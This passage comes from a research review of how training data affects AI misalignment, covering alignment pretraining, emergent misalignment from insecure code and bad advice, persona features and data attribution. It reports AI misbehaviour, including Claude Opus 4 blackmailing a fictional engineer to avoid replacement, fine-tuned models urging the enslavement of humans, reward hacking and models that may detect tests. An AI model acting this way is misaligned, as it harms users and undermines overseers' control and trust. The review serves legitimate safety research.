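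Part of the imbalance may come from what the web already contains. The team labelled 529 documents to test its filter and found that naturally occurring depictions of well-behaved AI were rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of existing depictions of an AI in such a situation show it behaving badly, and that the added documents double the number of depictions. Adding bad examples would raise that share only to 95%, whereas adding good ones would cut it to 45%.

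### Documents added early and late

The misaligned documents did much more harm when the model trained on them late. The team made more models with only 500 million tokens of added documents. Some trained on these documents during midtraining, and others trained on them in an extra billion tokens at the very end, half of which was text repeated from midtraining. The next table shows results on questions with matching documents, before and after identical post-training.

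| Added documents | When | Tokens added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Misaligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI | Midtraining only | 500 million | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned AI | At the end | 500 million | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Aligned AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI | Midtraining only | 500 million | 6.0% | 24.2% |
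| Aligned AI | At the end | 500 million | 0.9% | 15.2% |

In models tested before post-training, 500 million tokens of harmful documents added late had a larger effect than 5.5 billion tokens spread across the whole of pretraining. The late documents also affected answers to questions they didn't cover, where the rate of misbehaviour rose from 40% to 60% with documents added in midtraining and to 68% with documents added at the end. The harmful documents failed to generalise only when they were spread throughout pretraining.

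The first two misaligned models trained on the same artificial documents in midtraining, but one had also trained on 5 billion tokens of misaligned-AI text before that. Surprisingly, that model chose the misaligned option 16 points less often. Its rate fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain this or find an obvious error in their set-up. They trained only one model for each condition, so some of the difference could be chance, but total exposure to harmful text is still a poor predictor of these results.

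The models were then fine-tuned on 2.15 million conversations and trained with DPO. Afterwards, the model with misaligned documents throughout was less misaligned than the unfiltered model (27% against 35%). The gap was similar on questions without matching documents (19% against 29%). Tice's team points to Li and colleagues' explanation for their 4chan result, that bad behaviour is easier to train away when the model has a cleaner internal concept of it.

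The models with late documents had also trained on examples of misaligned AI, but they ended up worse than the unfiltered model because they started with higher rates. Post-training still lowered the rates of all three models with misaligned documents by 23 to 28 points, compared with 10 for the unfiltered model. A high rate has more room to fall, but that can't fully explain the difference. On questions without matching documents, the unfiltered model and the model with misaligned documents throughout both started at 40%, and post-training lowered their rates by 10 and 21 points respectively. So examples of misaligned AI may well make post-training more effective, although the team did not check whether the models' internal concepts had changed.

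Developers could not rely on this benefit, because harmful text added late in training had a lasting effect. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* also found this effect with a smaller set of documents added only in midtraining. These documents raised the rate from 41% to 61%. After post-training, the model was still worse than the unfiltered one, with a rate of 60% compared with 46%.

All the aligned models got worse during post-training, some slightly and some considerably, but they still did much better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues attribute the decline to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concerned harmful requests and toxicity, while the test questions are about deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour by the AI itself.

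The draft had also reported that harmless fine-tuning undid much of the safety gained in post-training. When the team repeated the test with about 100 times as much data, the effect disappeared, and they withdrew the claim. In the final version, models kept roughly the same rates through another 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code.

### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

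Adding aligned documents lowered the rate far more than filtering did, and it made filtering almost redundant. When the team added aligned documents throughout pretraining, the rate before post-training was 4% with filtered text and 9% with unfiltered text. After post-training, it was 16% with filtered text and 13% with unfiltered text, so filtering no longer helped.

The likely reason is that many of the aligned documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action, sees why it is tempting and rejects it. The filtered model's training data contained few examples of an AI facing such a choice. Maini and colleagues found a similar pattern with toxic text, where rewriting harmful pages worked better than removing them.

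The filter was also too broad to show how much harm hostile portrayals of AI had done. It removed any document that mentioned an AI company, a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or one of many technical terms, as well as any that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, including a news report on the ethics of military AI and a podcast transcript that briefly mentioned war between humans and another intelligent species. The team replaced the flagged documents with repeats of others. General ability barely changed, but the 14-point fall in misaligned choices could come from losing neutral discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals. Removing only the hostile portrayals would be a better test.

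Filtering out text about AI could backfire. In the online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one researcher gave the example of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task. A model that has never read about reward hacking might try it less often, but if it discovered it anyway, it would have less basis for recognising it as bad and correcting it. The paper's team replied that it does not recommend filtering out text about AI, partly because models trained without it would give worse advice on AI risk.

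Adding good examples may also carry a risk. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that a sufficiently capable model could recognise the artificial documents as fabricated and come to distrust the people who made them. The essay presents this as speculation, and there is no experimental evidence for it so far. A critic replied that developers could tell the model that the documents are artificial and explain their purpose, which seems an easy precaution.

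### Objections to the two-choice test

The most obvious weakness is that the team wrote its documents around the test questions. The team also tried 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories had no connection to the test questions, and they lowered the rate far less than the main documents did. One commenter took this as a sign that much of the main effect came from similarity to the test. The team answered that long stories are mostly plot and scenery, with perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how an AI should behave. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment can't separate them because the stories differed from the main documents in both respects.

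The textbook questions only partly address this objection. They had no matching documents, but the same model wrote them in the same format on overlapping topics. Personality tests were less similar to the training documents and showed a narrower effect. Before post-training, the aligned documents lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but barely affected broad traits such as extraversion. Post-training then removed most of the differences.

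Picking an option is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. The team checked the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions have a clear right answer, but it also means a model can get a perfect score just by recognising what the questioner wants. Good scores did not make the models robust either, as all four developed emergent misalignment when the team fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

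Another commenter doubted that text about AI is the main source of danger, because a capable system with almost any goal could work out that more power would help, even if it had never read stories about AIs seizing power. In that case, good examples might remove the early warning signs without fixing the underlying problem. Experiments on small models that answer two-choice questions can't settle this.

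### Tests by AI companies

The best direct replication found that the effect mostly disappeared outside the original test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. This stage used mainly mathematics, coding and reasoning questions and included no safety training.

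On the two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On seven chat tests and a set of agent tests, the models with aligned and misaligned documents showed no consistent difference. The model with aligned documents did better on a blackmail test, but the model with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On the chat tests, both did at least as well as the model with no added documents. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI misbehaviour of any kind may make the subject more salient, so that the model learns good behaviour faster in reinforcement learning. It notes that the documents might instead have made the models better at recognising when they are being tested.

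In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Anthropic believes the "original source" of this behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil (Euronews, 2026). In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, so when the model had to use tools in an unfamiliar dilemma, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. Their supporting experiments include a scenario in which the model misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude.

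The researchers then trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

These results show that good documents can help, but not that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail. The team added good text without removing the bad, and a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Results from later models don't establish the cause either. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public account, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, while Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. But the company changed several parts of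 its safety training in the meantime, and it trained Haiku 4.5 directly on scenarios resembling the test.

The type of good example also mattered more than the amount. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude on 30 million tokens of transcripts in which an AI passed up opportunities to misbehave much like those in the test, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI's answers also discussed its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Just 3 million tokens of thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of transcripts that closely resembled the test.

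The two companies may have got different results because they used different reinforcement learning after training on the documents. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which encourages the same conduct as good documents, while OpenAI rewarded correct answers. Anthropic's documents also described a named character and the reasons for its values. Such documents aren't always enough, however. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes weeks of failed attempts to do something similar with Gemini 3 Flash. The documents eventually improved results on most of the four safety tests, but early versions of the model could list the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

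Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a small amount of conflicting fine-tuning data can override a large number of documents. They invented a world in which AIs assign crews to trading voyages, and trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice of crew. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

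The documents also had a limited effect on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Even when every fine-tuning example followed the charter, the model obeyed two such rules only 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. The benefit shrank further when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions.

The reversal is less surprising than it looks from the 2% figure, because the other 98% of the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives. Only the 164 examples showed the model which motive should take priority, much as poisoned examples can be the only ones that contain a trigger.

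## Fine-tuning on insecure code and bad advice

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour even on subjects the examples never mention. Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case, and it provides some of the cleanest evidence on how the type of harmful data affects behaviour, because researchers have kept the number of examples fixed while changing what they mean.

### Insecure code with and without a reason

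Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security holes. On new programming requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For example, it praised Nazi ideology and claimed that AIs should enslave humans. Weaker models showed almost no such effect, but the more capable GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

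Two controls show that the amount of fine-tuning did not cause the misalignment. Models trained in much the same way on secure code did not become similarly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the teaching version of the dataset, in which users had asked for the insecure code.

The teaching control is more informative than the secure-code control. Domingues and colleagues point out that the secure and insecure datasets share less than 5% of their requests, so they differ in more than the safety of the code. The teaching version differs from the original insecure dataset only in its requests, so both contain the same number of insecure programs.

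Betley and colleagues also used data with almost no harmful content, in which a filter for dangerous subjects would have found very little. They told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences of numbers, and deleted the instruction from the resulting examples. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Fine-tuning on these examples caused misalignment, while sequences that GPT-4o had produced without the instruction, or when told to be helpful, had little or no effect.

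The format of the test also affected how often models gave misaligned answers. The model trained on numbers did so most often when the questions had the same layout as its training examples. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had shown no misalignment on the ordinary questions.

A base model fine-tuned on insecure code also became misaligned, so post-training is not the cause of the effect. Stopping fine-tuning early doesn't seem to be a remedy, because misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, became visible after about 40 training steps, while the model was still getting better at the coding task.

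### Different thresholds for code and health advice

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to advice. The team, based at OpenAI, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The correct answers are a better control than the original secure code because all three versions used the same questions. Training on the wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, while training on the correct ones did not.

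The team then mixed good and bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. With code, mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the examples (4,500) were insecure, while with subtly wrong health advice, 25% (1,500) was enough. The number and proportion of bad examples rose together, so the experiment doesn't show which one matters, but neither can be used to predict misalignment unless the kind of example is also known.

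Part of this threefold gap may come from the measurement, because models trained on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which the grader did not count as misaligned. Wang and colleagues also attribute the weaker effect of insecure code to how they produced the data, rather than to anything special about programming.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (October 2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fine-tuned models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They then repeated the training with ordinary chat added to each dataset, which reduced the proportion of harmful examples but kept their number the same. Adding chat lowered the misalignment rate slightly in some cases. The subject of the advice made a much larger difference, with financial advice causing the most misalignment and medical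 advice the least.

Wang and colleagues found that bad financial and medical advice caused similar amounts of misalignment, so the evidence does not establish that finance is especially harmful to train on. Minder and colleagues used different datasets, so the gap they found may reflect how the examples were written more than their subject.

The weak effect of ordinary chat is also some evidence against the idea that clean data helps where it competes with harmful data, because general conversation should resemble the test questions at least as much as investment tips do. Perhaps ordinary chat offers little competition because it contains few questions that invite a malicious answer. Even a low rate of misalignment after mixing may be misleading, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that misalignment can reappear when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

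### Subtle and obvious errors

Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Many of the obvious errors were cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones had more technical detail and sounded plausible. A filter would presumably catch the cartoonish errors first and leave the subtle, slightly more damaging ones in the data.

However, the difference is small, and the scoring may explain some of it. Models trained on obvious errors gave absurd or satirical answers more often. Wang and colleagues classed these answers as incoherent and replaced them with new ones, which could have lowered the measured rate for those models. It is safer to conclude that making bad advice less blatant doesn't make it less harmful as training data. Averages over a dataset also hide differences between examples, and *The Unequal Influence of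 Bad Advice* (2026) found that some contribute much more than others.

### The persona explanation

To explain why bad car advice can make a model recommend crime, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters that would give such answers. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model does too.

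A simple model shows how this could follow from ordinary training. Suppose the model puts a weight m on a malicious character and 1 − m on a helpful one. If the malicious character would give a certain answer with probability a, and the helpful one with probability b, the probability of that answer is

P = m × a + (1 − m) × b.

Suppose a model acts as a malicious assistant with probability m and as a helpful one otherwise. If the malicious assistant would give an insecure answer with probability a, and the helpful one with probability b, the model gives that answer with probability P = ma + (1 − m)b. Raising m therefore changes P at a rate of a − b. For an innocent programming request, a might be 0.5 and b 0.001. Raising m from 0.01 to 0.5 then raises P from 0.006 to 0.25, so training on the insecure answer favours a larger m. If the user has asked for insecure code to use in a class, a helpful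 assistant would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so a equals b and changing m does not affect the loss. This would explain why training on the same code was harmless in the teaching control.

The team looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers, strengthened or weakened each one, and found that ten had a strong effect on misalignment.

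The team named the strongest of these the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Several of the other nine features activate on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

Evidence from reinforcement learning supports the same conclusion. The team trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Broad misalignment still appeared, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. This is easier to explain if the model already had a representation of bad behaviour that training could strengthen. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

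### Internal changes before visible ones

The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples (300 of 6,000) were bad. At that level, the misalignment score was still zero for both code and health advice. So increasing the amount of bad data can gradually change a model's internal activity, while its behaviour appears to change only above a threshold.

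The softmax function may explain why malicious answers can seem to appear suddenly even when their logits rise steadily. Suppose a malicious answer starts with a logit 9 below that of a good one, which gives it a probability of about 0.01%. Raising its logit by 4 brings the probability to 0.7%, which a short test could easily miss. Raising the logit by another 4 brings the probability to 27%.

The feature could therefore serve as an early warning. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. But Wang and colleagues knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for when they chose the feature, and they acknowledge that finding an unknown problem this way would be harder.

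### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

The persona explanation does not account for why a model becomes broadly misaligned when it could lower its loss just as well by learning to give bad medical advice and changing nothing else. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner et al., 2026) reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the broad misalignment.

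The team showed that the narrow solution exists but that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it. To get it, they had to add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

total loss = loss on the bad examples + β × KL divergence.

The number β sets the strength of the penalty on unwanted changes in the model's predictions. With this penalty, the model could learn the bad advice without becoming generally misaligned.

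Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions. The broad one reached a lower loss on the training task and was more robust to perturbations. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text, which suggests that it uses a distinction the model had already learned.

A narrow rule, such as "give bad advice, but only about medicine", also has to include a condition. If every fine-tuning example is about medicine, learning that condition doesn't reduce the loss. The amount of bad advice may therefore matter less than whether the data shows where the bad behaviour should stop.

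### Reversing the effect with good examples

Reversing the misalignment took far fewer examples than producing it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had trained on 6,000 insecure programs on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, or about 140 examples (they report 120), its misalignment rate was 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, lowering the rate to 0.5%.

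The timing of secure examples seems to matter more than their number. When 75% of the mixture was insecure code, 1,500 secure examples failed to prevent mild misalignment, but fewer than a tenth as many were enough when they came at the end of training. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in their backdoor experiments, where clean data counteracted the backdoor much more when it came after the poisoned data than when the two were mixed.

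The recovery was less complete than the rates suggest, because some other misaligned behaviours did not return fully to their original levels within 180 steps. The model that had recovered through health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one that had recovered through secure code, so training on another subject had suppressed the broad misbehaviour without undoing what the model first learned from insecure code.

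Quick recovery may also depend on superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. After the team matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. They attribute much of the apparently rapid recovery to the difference in length.

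### A challenge from data format

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a generally evil character. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure the distance between each of 822 test questions and the fine-tuning data. The closer a question was to the data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

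This figure probably overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. The team averaged the scores of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported results from the layer where the correlation was strongest. For the advice datasets, the closest questions also tended to be the most open-ended, and such questions leave more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where the closest questions didn't tend to be more open-ended.

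Their experiment on format is more direct. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that a function returned the same harmful recommendation, and rewrote insecure code as advice. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions, although the content was the same. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues needed so much more insecure code than health advice.

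Format also affected how the models changed internally. For each fine-tuned model, Li, Dai and colleagues found the direction in its internal activity that separated misaligned answers from others. The table compares the direction from bad medical advice with those from other datasets. A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Model | Dataset compared with bad medical advice | Similarity |
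|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Unpopular aesthetic preferences, as chat | 0.80 |
| Qwen | The same medical advice, as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Unpopular aesthetic preferences, as code | −0.12 |

Bad medical advice was more similar to harmless but eccentric tastes in music than to the same medical advice written as code. A filter that sorts data by subject would wrongly group the two sets of medical advice together.

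Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal direction, but the table suggests that this holds only for datasets of similar format. When Li, Dai and colleagues removed an insecure-code model's direction from a model trained on medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%.

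These results count against a single evil persona that is equally active everywhere. They are weaker evidence against the view that fine-tuning strengthens several bad characters to different degrees, depending on the context. The team also tested personas directly by instructing four models to be evil. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was close to zero, unlike in the fine-tuned models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the four values ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and in one model the instruction produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning.

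### Which harms follow from which data

The category of harmful training data is not a good guide to how a model will misbehave, because the effects of bad medical advice are not limited to medical harm, nor those of insecure code to security problems. Wang and colleagues tested their models on several kinds of misbehaviour and found that each dataset produced a different pattern. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Within the same subject, models trained on subtle errors recommended illegal actions less often than those trained on obvious ones.

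The eight-behaviour benchmark of Domingues and colleagues gives a broader picture. It covers 104 combinations of model and dataset, and it leaves out test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so that it measures only harm that has spread. For each behaviour, the team compared the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′, and calculated

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time. For instance, if a model's rate of deception rises from 60% to 76%, the shift is 0.16 / 0.40, or 0.4.

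Models with the same overall misalignment rate often had quite different profiles. Among 1,317 pairs with identical rates on the eight standard questions, the typical pair differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart. Repeated measurements of the same model differed by only about 0.07. The profiles became more alike at high overall rates, perhaps because they had less room to differ.

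The subject of the training data did not reliably predict which behaviour changed most. Deception showed the largest shift for nine of the thirteen datasets. Training on wrong answers to mathematics problems produced a score of 0.00 on the standard questions but a shift of 0.31 in deception. Screening the data for harmful subjects would probably have missed the mathematics dataset, and the standard test would then have shown no problem.

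The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of data. Averaged over the same thirteen datasets and all the behaviours, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models were the least affected, but neither age nor size predicted the order of the others. The team suspects that its fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen's unusual architecture, so Qwen may be less resistant than it appears. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so small differences are unreliable.

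Compliance with harmful requests spreads across categories even more readily. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on one category of harmful request generally made models comply with requests in the others too. The main exception was the model trained on privacy violations. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggests this happens because different kinds of harmful answer depend partly on the same small set of parameters. Removing the parameters that supported one kind also reduced the others. A developer who filters one category of harmful compliance out of the fine-tuning data but leaves another in may therefore gain little protection.

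## Which harmful examples do the damage

Most of the fine-tuning experiments described so far treat the bad answers in a dataset as interchangeable. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They took wrong answers about careers, cars and education from Wang and colleagues' datasets, and fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples from one subject at a time. They then estimated how much each example contributed to emergent misalignment, removed some examples based on those estimates, and retrained the model.

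### Estimating the influence of one example

Researchers call this training-data attribution. The direct way to measure an example's influence would be to retrain the model without it, but doing that 5,900 times would cost far too much. An influence function estimates the result from gradients instead:

dφ/dw_m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_m.

Here φ measures the model's tendency to give misaligned answers, and w_m is the weight of example m in training. The left side is the change in φ for a small increase in that weight. On the right, ∇ℓ_m is the gradient of the loss on example m, a list with one number for each parameter, and ∇φ is the same kind of list for φ. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves around the trained model, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The raised T makes ∇φ a row, so the product is a single number.

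*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivation. If example m gets a little extra weight, ε, the parameters move until the example's pull, ε∇ℓ_m, balances the pull back towards the old minimum, which is H times the change in the parameters. The parameters therefore change by −εH⁻¹∇ℓ_m, and multiplying this by ∇φ gives the change in behaviour.

In a model with one parameter, let H be 2, the example's gradient be −0.4 and the behaviour's gradient be 0.5. The influence is −0.5 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.1, so giving the example more weight makes the model more misaligned. Removing the example from a dataset of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n and lowers φ by 0.1/n.

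In practice this is less exact. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of neural networks. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, so Paulo and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC. Ignoring the Hessian and measuring only how closely the two gradients aligned worked nearly as well. ∇φ came from the answers of a model that was already misaligned, so this kind of attribution can explain a failure but can't be used to predict the first one. The team tested its scores by retraining 12 times for each set of removed examples, with different random seeds and data orders.

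### Removing bad career advice

The table shows what happened when the team used different methods to choose which 20% of the career advice (1,180 examples) to remove. WildGuard is a classifier that rates how harmful a question or answer is.

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
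| 20% rated most harmful by WildGuard | little change |
| 20% rated least harmful by WildGuard | about 47% |

Removing the same amount of bad advice could therefore lower the rate by 5 points or raise it by nearly 10. The increase suggests that weaker bad advice had been diluting the stronger kind. Repeating the remaining examples to make up the missing training steps hardly changed the results, so the increase didn't come from training for fewer steps.

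The amount of bad advice mattered even less when the team did the opposite and kept only a small part of the data. A random 5%, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set, in fewer than 20 training steps of 16 examples each. At this size, misalignment rates ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which examples were kept. A single pass over 1% of the data caused little misalignment. When the team repeated the 1% subsets to match the number of steps used for the full set, the 59 most influential examples produced most of the original effect, and the 59 least influential produced almost none.

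Influence also varied gradually across the dataset. The team sorted the examples by influence into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. The model trained on the most influential tenth had a rate about 20 points above that of a model trained on a random tenth, and the one trained on the least influential tenth was about 20 points below, with a fairly steady trend in between.

Part of the difference is that some examples teach the narrow task better. A model trained on the least influential 20% also gave bad career advice less often, just under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. The team found no convincing explanation for the rest of the difference. A judge model rated each example for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm, subtlety and the user's vulnerability. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate.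 An example's length and training loss barely predicted its influence.

The most influential examples include advice to get a typewriting certificate to succeed in tech, and advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. An example that recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience is among the least influential. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect, but that difference was too small and uncertain to be strong evidence.

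### Differences between models

An example that strongly influences one model may have little effect on another. Paulo and colleagues compared the rankings from models in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The rank correlation between two models was usually 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. The correlation between two training runs of the same model was much higher, at 0.75 to 0.85, so random noise can't explain most of the disagreement between models.

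Retraining gave the same result. Scores from another model still helped to choose which examples to remove from OLMo's data, but less than OLMo's own scores did, and scores from models in the same family were not clearly more useful than scores from other models. A developer therefore can't compile one list of the most damaging examples and expect it to work for every model.

### Deleting examples and correcting them

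If a random 5% of a dataset does as much harm as all of it, deleting some of the bad examples should do little to reduce the harm. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B, starting with a dataset of 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and 6,849 of ordinary chat. One version of the experiment deleted a random part of the bad advice, and another replaced the same answers with correct ones. Every model trained for 857 steps.

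| Change to the data | Bad examples left | Their share of the data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,849 | 50% | 28.5% |
| 25% deleted | 5,137 | 43% | 26.8% |
| 25% corrected | 5,137 | 37.5% | 19.5% |
| 50% deleted | 3,424 | 33% | 26.3% |
| 50% corrected | 3,424 | 25% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad advice cut the count by half and both the proportion and the exposure by a third, yet the misalignment rate fell by only 2.2 points. Correcting the same answers left as many bad examples as deleting them, but halved the rate. The proportion was somewhat lower after correction, but that can't be the whole reason. Epifano also deleted 25% and added the same number of human answers to questions about bicycles, pets and home improvement, so that the amount of bad advice was the same by every measure as in the version with 25% corrected. The misalignment rate was 26.3% with the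 added answers and 19.5% with the corrections. Adding correct answers to new medical questions instead gave a rate of 23.1%.

This fits the idea that clean data helps most where it competes with harmful data. Rewording the bad answers without correcting them brought no benefit, so the benefit seems to come from the correct content. The exact gaps are uncertain because each result comes from only three training runs, or six for the new medical questions, and from a small addition to one layer of the network.

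Epifano also found that a judge model was better than attribution at choosing which examples to correct. Correcting the 685 examples that the judge rated most harmful lowered the rate to 22.3%, compared with 25.1% for the 685 with the highest attribution scores, of which 159 were harmless chat. Paulo and colleagues had found that WildGuard did worse than attribution, but almost all of their examples were harmful, so a classifier had little to separate. When they tried an even mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard and attribution performed about equally well.

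### Attribution in realistic datasets

Real post-training data contains few harmful examples, and nobody has labelled them. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied the 378,341 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2 with DPO. The finished model had a flaw that nobody had planted. It usually refused harmful requests, but complied about 7.6% of the time if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

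The method represents each pair by the difference in the model's internal activity between the preferred and the rejected answer. It then ranks the pairs by how closely this difference matches the change in activity between refusing and complying. The next table shows the rate of harmful responses after removing the top-ranked pairs and retraining.

| How the team chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
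|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Gradient-based attribution | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Internal activity | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Toxicity rating by a judge model | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

Removing 0.8% of the data halved the rate. Random removal gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%, so the smaller gaps between methods mean little. Many of the top-ranked pairs were harmful requests where the dataset's labels preferred the compliant answer to the refusal. When the team swapped the labels of 30,000 pairs instead of deleting them, the rate fell to 1.7%, though the model became slightly worse at mathematics. A filter for harmful subjects would have removed pairs that taught refusal along with those that taught compliance.

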